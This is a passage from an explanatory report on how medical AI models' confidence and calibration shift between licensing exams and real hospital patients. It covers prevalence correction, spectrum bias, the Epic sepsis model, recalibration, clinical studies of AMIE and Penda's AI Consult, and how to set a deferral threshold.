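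Correcting for prevalence can therefore change the model's answer as well as its confidence, which temperature scaling never does. After the correction, the model would answer "no disease" for the patients with the finding, with 84% confidence. If there are several possible diagnoses, the hospital can multiply the model's confidence in each diagnosis by that diagnosis's share of local patients, divide by its share of exam cases, and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

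This correction assumes that findings are distributed the same way in both settings among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. That is doubtful for exams, because exam patients without the disease usually have something that resembles it, while many clinic patients without it have a minor illness.

The closest data on how disease frequencies differ come from radiology teaching cases, not licensing exams. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 360 public teaching cases with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the routine ones, so the odds of a rare disease were about nine times as high in the teaching set. By the formula, a model that is 90% confident of a rare disease on a teaching case should be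 about 50% confident on a routine one.

This is only a rough guide, because Wu and colleagues used different official lists of rare diseases for the two sets. They also took equal numbers of cases from nine subspecialties, so neither set has a natural mix. Licensing exams probably contain fewer rare diseases than teaching collections, since the NBME tells question writers to prefer common or potentially catastrophic problems.

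The change of setting also affected which diseases the models were good at. Given only the patient's history, nine of ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases. In the routine cases, seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases. Only 31 of the routine cases involved rare diseases, and some of the models may have seen the teaching cases in training.

### Which prevalence does a language model assume?

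The formula requires the prevalence built into the model's confidence. For a language model, this may match neither the share of exam cases with the disease nor the share of real patients who have it.

One possible source is how often words appear in the training text. *Counting Clues* (2025) ranks diagnoses by how often they appear alongside the patient's findings in large collections of web text, and this simple method can match a language model. Language models may not work the same way, but if they rely partly on such frequencies, their confidence will reflect how often people write about a disease, which may differ greatly from how often it occurs among a clinic's patients.

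*MoBayes* (2026) found that a language model working alone did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, and attributed this to how often diseases appear in medical text. A system that used separate tables linking symptoms to diseases did almost equally well on both. The test used 49 diseases from DDXPlus, a set of computer-generated patients, and such data probably suits a system built on these tables. Keeping the tables separate from the language model is still useful because it could let a hospital supply its own prevalences. If a model already favors common diseases, adjusting it as though it assumed a prevalence of 50% would overcorrect.

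Researchers can also ask a model directly for the probability of a disease. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 100 times on each case from Morgan and colleagues' survey of 553 practitioners. The table shows the median estimates, with the range supported by evidence in brackets.

| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
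|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 25% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 1% (0.2–0.3%) | 8% (3–9%) | 0.2% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 3% (1–4%) | 69% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–3%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 26% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

In every case, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' both before testing and after a negative result. It was less accurate after positive results. Its estimates for the heart patient imply that a positive stress test multiplies the odds of disease by about 72, compared with 21 for the practitioners and roughly 2 to 3 according to the evidence. Its median estimate also rose from 3% to 5% after a negative stress test, when it should have fallen.

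A fifth case was a basic statistics problem whose correct answer was 2%. GPT-4 got it right, while the practitioners' median answer was 95%. So GPT-4 could do the calculation when the task called for it, but its estimates for realistic patients were often far off. Rodman and colleagues ran the test in October 2023, and newer models may do better.

*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, on the records of 660 real hospital patients. The task was to predict whether each patient had sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure, which affected 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients. Neither token probability nor stated probability could separate patients with a condition from those without it, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51.

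The calibration results show how much a good ECE can depend on prevalence. The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient or the condition. One model's ECE was 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 for abnormal heart rhythm and 0.21 for heart failure. The model looked best calibrated for sepsis because its prevalence happened to be closest to a third.

Stated probabilities were unstable as well. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt reduced one model's ECE for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. A model can achieve 0.01 by giving every patient a probability of about 11%, which would be useless for choosing whom to treat. Gao and colleagues tested small or old models on tables of vital signs and lab results turned into text, so current models may well do better. But their subtitle, "Next-Word Probability Is Not Pre-test Probability", applies to newer models too. The probability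 that a model will write "yes" next can be used to estimate the share of similar patients who have the disease only if someone has checked that the two agree.

### Typical and atypical patients

Calibration can also fail when every disease is exactly as common as on the exam. Suppose the vendor's model gives 90% confidence to a group of answers, and 80% of these are about textbook cases and 20% about atypical ones. If it gets 95% of the textbook cases and 70% of the atypical ones right, its accuracy is

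0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%.

The model is perfectly calibrated on the exam. In a hospital where 40% of the cases are textbook and 60% atypical, its accuracy becomes

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%.

The error rate doubles, although the model is as good as before on each kind of case. It becomes miscalibrated because it gives both kinds the same confidence. If it had given 95% to the textbook cases and 70% to the atypical ones, it would have been calibrated in both settings.

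Diagnostic tests have a similar problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in 1978 that a test can look misleadingly good if it is evaluated on too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer that looked promising at first but later disappointed doctors. Researchers now call this problem spectrum bias or the spectrum effect.

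*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopedic patients. The test detects 97% of the infections and correctly clears 97% of the other patients, so about 96% of its positive results are right. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence of infection uses Bayes' theorem to adjust that figure to 78%. But a second study, of the general population, finds that the test detects only 72% of infections and clears 92% of uninfected people. With those rates and the same 10% prevalence, only 50% of positive results are right, so correcting for prevalence alone accounted for less than half of the drop from 96%.

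Real tests vary like this too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for heart disease in which the likelihood ratio of a positive result was 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that test performance varied with prevalence.

Exams resemble the study of the 40 infected patients, because question writers choose how many cases have each disease and how clear each case is. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, warns that studies which select sick and healthy people separately cannot provide the probability of disease before or after a test. Such studies also tend to include patients whose condition is unusually clear-cut.

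### Findings that the record lacks or gets wrong

A model can only use the facts it receives. The finding in the table above made the disease 90% likely on the exam. Suppose hospital staff mistakenly record the finding in 5% of the patients who don't have it. Even at the exam's prevalence, the disease would then be only 83% likely when the record mentions the finding. At the clinic's prevalence of 2%, it would be 9% likely instead of 16%.

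*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compared exam questions with real medical records. The researchers matched each MedQA question to 10 notes in which a doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the right answer, a drug or a diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the patient cases. Even when it had answered the exam question correctly, it got 29% of the matching patient cases right. Llama 3 did best of the seven models on this measure, with 56%.

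Prevalence can't explain this drop, because every question had the same number of matching patients. Alaa and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the patient cases had no answer options and because real notes contain many irrelevant details, whereas exam cases include only what the reader needs. GPT-4 also often failed to give an answer, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. The experiment shows that accuracy can fall steeply, but it covered older models and did not measure their confidence, so we can't tell whether confidence would have fallen too.

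Software can add further errors to the record. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether three language models preserved doctors' expressions of doubt when summarizing or revising 1,200 clinical documents. All three kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the statements they kept into definite claims, the equivalent of changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". More careful instructions helped slightly. Given such a summary, the vendor's model could assign high confidence to a diagnosis that the doctor had only suspected.

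### Why calibration may fail when discrimination holds

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains why some shifts harm calibration and others harm discrimination. The answer depends on whether a model predicts causes from effects or effects from causes.

Diagnosis usually works from effects to causes. For example, pneumonia causes a fever, and the doctor sees the fever. Suppose two clinics differ only in how common pneumonia is. The share of pneumonia patients who have a fever is then the same in both clinics, and so is the share of other patients who have one. A model that uses fever to separate pneumonia patients from the others will have the same AUROC in both clinics, but its calibration will change.

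Prognosis usually means predicting effects from their causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. If one clinic has older patients, but age and cholesterol affect the risk in the same way everywhere, a perfectly calibrated model will stay calibrated there, though its AUROC may rise or fall.

To test the theory, van Amsterdam used 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. As expected, the variance of changes in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, the test was limited because only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and it covered only the half of the theory about AUROC because the data did not include calibration.

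The theory's AUROC measures how well the model separates patients with a disease from those without it. For the single finding in the table above, it is 0.70 on the exam and in the clinic, as the theory predicts. But selective deferral depends on a different AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.10 if the model keeps its exam confidences. A vendor could therefore truthfully report stable discrimination for the disease even though deferring the model's least confident answers had become worse than deferring at random.

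Few models fit either description exactly. A language model reading a case will use both risk factors such as age, which can cause a disease, and symptoms, which the disease causes. Atypical patients also break the assumption that findings are distributed the same way within each disease group, so they can worsen both calibration and discrimination.

If the vendor reports that calibration and discrimination both stayed the same at another hospital, the theory suggests asking whether that hospital's patients simply resembled those in the original test. According to van Amsterdam, a model has passed a more convincing test if one of these properties stays the same while the other changes.

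### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was poor. At the alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

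Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. At least part of the drop in AUROC therefore came from a change in how sepsis and its start were defined, rather than from a difference in patients.

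Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four systems that had tuned it this way. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
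|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, but the differences between hospitals remained large. Prevalence can't explain all of them. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth. If that had been the only difference, about 37% of Michigan's flagged encounters would have involved sepsis, but the actual figure was 13%.

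Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that begin outside the hospital. Michigan and Oregon treat more complex patients, and more of their sepsis cases begin after admission. This looks like the typicality problem, and local tuning did not remove it. A hospital also could not copy another's threshold, because a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

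### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration means adjusting a model's probabilities to match the outcomes of local patients. A common method for yes-or-no predictions is

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where *p* is the original probability and *p*′ the corrected one. The intercept *a* raises or lowers all the probabilities, and the slope *b* makes them more or less extreme. Correcting for a fall in prevalence from 50% to 2% needs only the intercept, with *a* = −3.89 and *b* = 1. When the assumed prevalence is unknown, as it is for a language model, the hospital can estimate *a* and *b* from local patients with a reference diagnosis.

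This works well if the model ranks patients correctly but gets the overall level of risk wrong. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model developed in Dutch primary care and then tested on 440 patients at a teaching hospital. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.84, depending on the version, but 40% to 50% more patients had sepsis than the model predicted. Raising all the probabilities would correct most of that error.

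Some language models need little correction. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) tested one on predicting a later complication in patients with brain hemorrhages. At three stages of care, its calibration slope was between 0.81 and 0.97 and its intercept was between −0.35 and −0.04, fairly close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. But its predictions were only slightly more informative than giving every patient the same probability. Its Brier scores were about 0.18 to 0.19. The reported figures imply that about 30% of the patients had the complication, so predicting 30% for everyone would have scored 0.21.

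Recalibration can't supply information that the model's confidence lacks. In the example with textbook and atypical cases, it would correctly lower the confidence from 90% to 80%. All of these cases would then fall below the hospital's threshold, even the textbook ones, which the model gets right 95% of the time. To keep the textbook cases, the hospital would need another way to tell them from the atypical ones. Recalibration can't restore a missing finding either, although it can lower confidence to reflect how often findings are missing on average.

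Fixing such problems usually requires better records or more training. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) tested whether models could recognize uncertain diagnoses in real hospital notes. The best model without further training on the task had an accuracy of 0.057, while models with that training reached 0.594 to 0.658. In Gao's study, a conventional model trained on the same hospital's patients had an ECE of 0.10 or less for all three conditions. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) found that locally trained models separated patients better than language models did in two hospital datasets.

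A hospital may not have enough cases of a rare disease to recalibrate on. In the clinic with 2% prevalence, 1,000 patients would include only 58 with the finding, about 9 of whom would have the disease. The estimated probability of disease in patients with the finding would be 16%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 27%. Pooling diseases would make the estimate more precise, but overconfidence about one disease could offset underconfidence about another, and both could go unnoticed.

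The result also depends on the reference diagnosis. If a hospital recalibrates a sepsis model using billing codes, the model's probabilities will match the rate of sepsis in those codes, which omit the cases that clinicians missed. The hospital should use the definition of sepsis that matters for treatment.

A correction applies only to patients like those whose data was used to make it. The emergency department and a specialist clinic in the same hospital may need different corrections, and each may need a new one if its patients change after launch. The vendor should therefore report calibration separately for each place where the hospital plans to use the model, and state how many local cases each result is based on. The hospital can then use the corrected probabilities, rather than the exam chart, to choose a threshold.

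## Testing calibration on real patient encounters

To check the vendor's 90% threshold, the hospital needs patients for whom it knows both the model's confidence and the eventual diagnosis. Researchers have tested language models on thousands of real records and in working clinics, and in some of these studies the models were as accurate as doctors. Few of the studies recorded how confident the models were.

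### From written cases to randomized trials

Researchers test diagnostic models in roughly six settings, each closer to ordinary care than the one before:

1. A written case gives the model all the relevant facts at once.
2. A simulated conversation makes the model ask for those facts, with an actor, a volunteer or another model playing the patient.
3. Past records bring in real patients, along with missing results and misleading notes. The model sees only what somebody chose to record.
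4. In silent running, the model assesses patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees its answers.
5. In supervised use, patients or clinicians see the answers, and a clinician can step in.
6. A randomized trial compares patients treated with and without the model, so it can show whether the model changes their outcomes.

Silent running is better for measuring calibration than the two settings that follow it. Once clinicians see the model's answers, those answers can influence the diagnoses that researchers later use to score the model. Also, if an alert persuades a doctor to correct a mistake, the final notes no longer contain the mistake that would show the alert was right.

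### How well exam scores predict clinical results

Kim and Yoon found a correlation of 0.59 between exam benchmarks and clinical performance, but 78% of their 702 "clinical" evaluations used written cases (271), quizzes (160) or board exams (114). The correlation is therefore mostly between one kind of test question and another.

The correlation also varied greatly with the task. The figures below are for MedQA, which predicted clinical performance better than the other benchmarks did.

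| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA score | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information | 0.28 | 13 |

When Kim and Yoon grouped the tasks by source instead, the correlation was 0.76 for board exams, 0.54 for written cases and 0.36 for "other" sources, which presumably include any evaluations on real records.

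These are rank correlations, and each task compared fewer than four models on average. They show whether models with better exam scores also tend to do better on the clinical task. The correlation could be 1 even if every model lost 40 percentage points in the clinic. A hospital could use the analysis to help choose between two vendors, but not to work out how far to lower a model's confidence of 90%.

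### When a person has to describe the symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to act out. The participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

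When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only partial information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose from them were not much more likely to be right.

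The incomplete descriptions would matter most to a hospital whose model works alone. If a model's 95% confidence was justified with the full text, and it stayed that confident in conversation, it would have been overconfident by about 26 percentage points. This figure understates the overconfidence because it counts the model as right if any one of its suggestions was relevant.

Bean and colleagues measured accuracy but not the models' confidence. Some participants formed their own impression of how confident the models were, and one explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

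Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. A vendor that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

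The participants were not ill, and patients may describe their own symptoms better than volunteers describe a scenario. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions.

Models' confidence has looked more useful in simulations. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) turned published case reports into simulated oral exams and compared the models' confidence in their provisional and final diagnoses. Larger changes in confidence were associated with larger improvements in the diagnosis, although calibration varied between models. However, doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, and they tend to choose instructive patients.

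### Replaying past records

Past records at least partly remove that selection. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital into cases for a model to work through. The model starts with the triage record and the patient's history, then orders tests one at a time, each with a price, and decides when to stop and name a diagnosis. Each order returns the patient's actual result. An earlier benchmark by Hager's team (2024) also returned real results on request, for 2,400 patients from the same database, but the model only had to choose among four abdominal diseases.

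Wu, Yang and colleagues tested ten open models on 400 of the visits. The best model was right about half the time. Every model missed at least 24% of the time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks and clots in the lung.

Choosing the tests was part of the difficulty. Each model also attempted the same visits with only the opening information, and again with the full record. Every model scored substantially higher with the full record than with the opening information alone, but most achieved only two-fifths to four-fifths of that improvement when they had to order the tests themselves. Models also had trouble for other reasons, since in 45% of the attempts that failed when they ordered their own tests, the same model also failed with the full record.

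Four emergency doctors in China did the exercise on 307 of the visits and averaged 2.70 on a five-point scale. Six of the nine models compared with them scored higher, and the best averaged 3.41. The doctors read machine-translated cases from an unfamiliar health system, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models compare with doctors in their own department.

Another emergency study, *Performance evaluation of large language models*, is more favorable to the models. It used the cases of 154 patients seen in a Chinese emergency department in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 got 90.0% of the main diagnoses right, and ChatGPT-4o and Grok3 each got 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for 15 junior doctors. This is good evidence that general-purpose models can match or beat junior doctors when both receive the same written information about real patients. The study measured accuracy, the breadth of the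 list of possible diagnoses and response time, but not whether the models were less confident in their wrong answers.

The answer to that question determines whether selective deferral would work. Suppose two models each diagnose 900 of 1,000 emergency patients correctly, and the hospital refers a patient to a doctor unless the model's confidence is above 90%. The first model is that confident about 700 patients and wrong about 20 of them, so the hospital refers the other 80 of its 100 errors to a doctor. The second is that confident about 950 patients and wrong about 85 of them, so the hospital refers only 15 of its errors. Because both models are 90% accurate, a study that reports only accuracy would not show this difference.

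Researchers could add a measure of confidence to the chest-pain exercise without collecting new data. They could use the method from *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), which calculates the model's probability for every candidate diagnosis after each new piece of evidence, treats the highest probability as the model's confidence, and computes an ECE. This could show whether a model becomes sure too early. When the models tested by Wu, Yang and colleagues missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available troponin results (a blood test for heart damage).

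Any calibration figure from those 400 visits would need correcting for case mix. The researchers balanced the sample across types of diagnosis, so 35% of the patients had a time-critical condition, compared with about 16% of all 9,302. Every patient had also been ill enough to be admitted, whereas in the emergency department the model would also be used for many people who go home the same day.

### Calibration measured on hospital records

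*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on real patient records. Open models received the full records of 183 patients from a breast cancer service and answered 1,664 questions with fixed answer options, such as which breast the tumor was in. The models had to find facts already written in the records, which is easier than making a diagnosis.

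| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | +3.8 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.1% | 0.045 | +2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | −12.3 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 93.7% | 0.193 | −19.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.5% | 0.238 | +11.4 points |

The first four models were almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors differed by a factor of five. The two Llama models are successive versions of the same product, yet one was slightly overconfident and the other clearly underconfident. If a hospital switched from one to the other and kept its threshold at 90%, a very different share of answers would pass.

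Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest ECE, but that doesn't show that a confidence threshold would catch its errors. Its average confidence was 98.8%, so at least 88% of its answers must have been above 90%. Its roughly 83 errors could be mostly among those answers or mostly among the rest. An AUROC would help settle this, but the paper's calibration measures don't include one. The paper does report the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin, which was 64 percentage points for this model. Given the low ECE, that bin can hold no more than about 6% of the answers, but those could be the ones that matter for catching errors.

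The questions were probably easier than those in everyday practice. One oncologist answered them all twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% on which the two answers differed. That made the answer key more reliable, but it removed many of the cases in which the record was ambiguous, where it is most important for a model to express low confidence.

An oncologist reviewed the 78 written answers from Llama-3.1-70B that an automatic grader had marked wrong, and judged 48 to be clinically significant errors, 15 to be harmless mistakes and 15 to be correct. The researchers did not report how confident the model had been in the 48 answers with clinically significant errors.

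For diagnosis itself, the evidence on real records is older or narrower. In Gao's study and the brain-hemorrhage study, the models' probabilities were little help in distinguishing between patients.

### A diagnostic chatbot in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a model's confidence with live patients. The study tested AMIE, a Google chatbot, at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Patients with urgent but non-emergency problems chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, while a physician watched. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 then saw a clinician and were included in the analysis. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's answers reviewed each patient's chart and settled on a final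 diagnosis.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). Its first choice, which is more relevant to a hospital that wants the model to act alone, was right in 55 (56%). Physicians who did not know which list was whose rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists as equally good in 67 cases, preferred the clinicians' in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. AMIE made its lists without seeing the patients' records or examining anybody. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but with 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be around 3%.

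AMIE also stated a probability for each diagnosis after every message, and the researchers logged these figures without showing them to patients or clinicians. Its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not it reached the right diagnosis. In the conversations that ended with the wrong first choice, its accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start. The researchers found no significant difference in confidence or uncertainty between the 55 successful conversations and the other 43.

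On this evidence, the hospital could not have used AMIE's stated probabilities to decide which patients to defer. The sample was small, with 55 right answers and 43 wrong ones, so the AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, and the probabilities may have been slightly informative. But if they had separated right answers from wrong ones as well as GPT-4o's token probabilities did on licensing questions, with an AUROC of 0.87, even a sample this small would almost certainly have shown it. The researchers did not test other sources of confidence, such as agreement between repeated answers.

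The pooled results also describe two models, because the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters. Clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, and reported having had a chance to read them in 44 of the 60 surveys they returned. For 35 patients, the final diagnosis was the clinician's best judgment, with no test or specialist to confirm it, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to score it.

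### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

In a much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o reviews it in the background and returns a color. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

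Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to independent physicians who reviewed the notes. Judging by the reported figures, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

The colors are a rough signal of confidence, but they don't correspond to probabilities. Penda reserves red for problems that are likely to cause harm or are severe, so a near-certain minor problem and an unlikely fatal one could both be red. Penda's staff also tuned the colors by rewriting the instructions and examples in the prompt, partly to keep clinicians from ignoring too many warnings.

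Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested the tool in a randomized trial. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya, to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant. Clinicians with the tool wrote more complete notes and made more appropriate diagnoses.

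If the two groups were about the same size, each had around 100 treatment failures. Even before adjusting for each clinician having treated many patients, these numbers are compatible with anything from almost a fifth fewer failures to over a third more. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the diagnosis, so a trial must be very large to detect a benefit or a harm. For the same reason, a low failure rate can't replace a reference diagnosis, because a model could misdiagnose many patients who then get better by themselves.

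Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and judged more than 90% to be safe and appropriate. This resembles a calibration check at one level of confidence, and the result is encouraging. A hospital considering deferral would need the same check on the green visits, where the model raises no concern and an error would go unnoticed.

### Confidence and scoring, study by study

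| Study | Setting | Confidence recorded | Scored against | Result for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Conversations about written scenarios | None | Doctors' lists of conditions | None |
| Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar | Simulated oral exams | Confidence in provisional and final diagnoses | Diagnoses in case reports | Calibration varied by model |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues | Past emergency records | None | Discharge diagnosis | None |
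| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Past cancer records | Probabilities of fixed answers | One oncologist's answers | ECE of 0.039 to 0.238, for finding facts |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Supervised use | Stated probabilities | Chart review after eight weeks | No significant difference between right and wrong |
| Korom and colleagues | Supervised use | Alert colors | Physicians' review of notes | None |
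| Agweyu and colleagues | Randomized trial | Alert severity | Treatment failure within 14 days | Over 90% of severe alerts appropriate |

Only Brodeur and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its diagnoses with its accuracy on live patients, and their result was unfavorable. The two studies that found useful or well-calibrated confidence were simulated or record-based, and used case reports and fact-finding questions. The studies differed in their models, tasks and measures of confidence, so they don't justify concluding that confidence generally becomes unreliable with real patients. But the vendor has no published favorable result from live patients to cite, and would have to produce its own.

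### Running the vendor's model silently

None of the seven studies ran a model's diagnoses silently from start to finish. The hospital could ask the vendor to do this before any patient's care depends on the model. The model would assess every eligible patient when it would normally act, using only the information available then. The hospital would store each answer and its confidence with a timestamp and hide both from the staff treating the patient.

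Including every eligible patient keeps the case mix realistic. The AMIE study enrolled about one in ten of the clinic's urgent care visits, and its participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other patients, partly because participation required a computer. It also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health problems. These are reasonable precautions for a first trial, but they leave open how well the model's confidence would match its accuracy in patients who were not enrolled.

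The test has to be much larger than the AMIE study. If the vendor's model accepted 49 of 98 patients and got 5 of them wrong, its error rate on accepted patients would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 22%. That range is too wide to distinguish an excellent system from a poor one. With 1,000 accepted patients and 50 errors, the interval would be 3.8% to 6.5%, which is precise enough to act on. The hospital would need a longer test or a separate sample of past cases to assess the model on the individual diseases it most fears missing.

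Clinicians should score at least a random sample of the answers themselves. Language models can score answers quickly, but their scores may be too high or too low. GPT-4.1's ratings of the Penda visits showed a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors with the tool, compared with 16% in the physicians' ratings. In the chest-pain study, an early version of the automatic judge scored answers 0.32 points lower than a physician did on the five-point scale, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions to remove the bias.

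A chatbot that interviews patients can't run completely silently, because its questions are part of the encounter. The AMIE study suggests a workable compromise where the patient talks to the chatbot before the appointment. To keep the reference diagnosis independent, the hospital would hide the chatbot's suggestions from the clinician until the clinician had recorded a diagnosis.

The hospital would also need a plan for urgent findings. If only the model flags a possible clot in the lung, somebody has to tell the treating team. A physician outside the team could watch for such cases and share the model's output when necessary. The analysts should then report those patients separately, because the model's warning may have led to the scan that confirmed the clot, while patients whose clots the model missed may never have been scanned.

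## Deciding when the model answers and when it defers

Suppose the hospital has finished its silent run and now knows, for a sample of its own patients, how confident the model was and whether the model was right. The hospital still has to decide how confident the model must be to answer rather than defer to a clinician. The vendor proposed 90%, but the right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, the resources a review takes, and how often the clinicians themselves would be wrong.

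### Working out the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, *r* the cost of a clinician's review, and *h* the probability that the clinician gets the case wrong. If the model answers, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it defers, the hospital pays *r* for the review and still faces an expected cost of *hL* from the clinician's errors. The model should therefore answer when

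$$(1-p)L \le r + hL, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p \ge 1 - h - \frac{r}{L}.$$

If one error counts as much as 100 reviews (*L* = 100 and *r* = 1), the threshold is 0.99 when the clinician never errs and 0.94 when the clinician errs on 5% of such cases.

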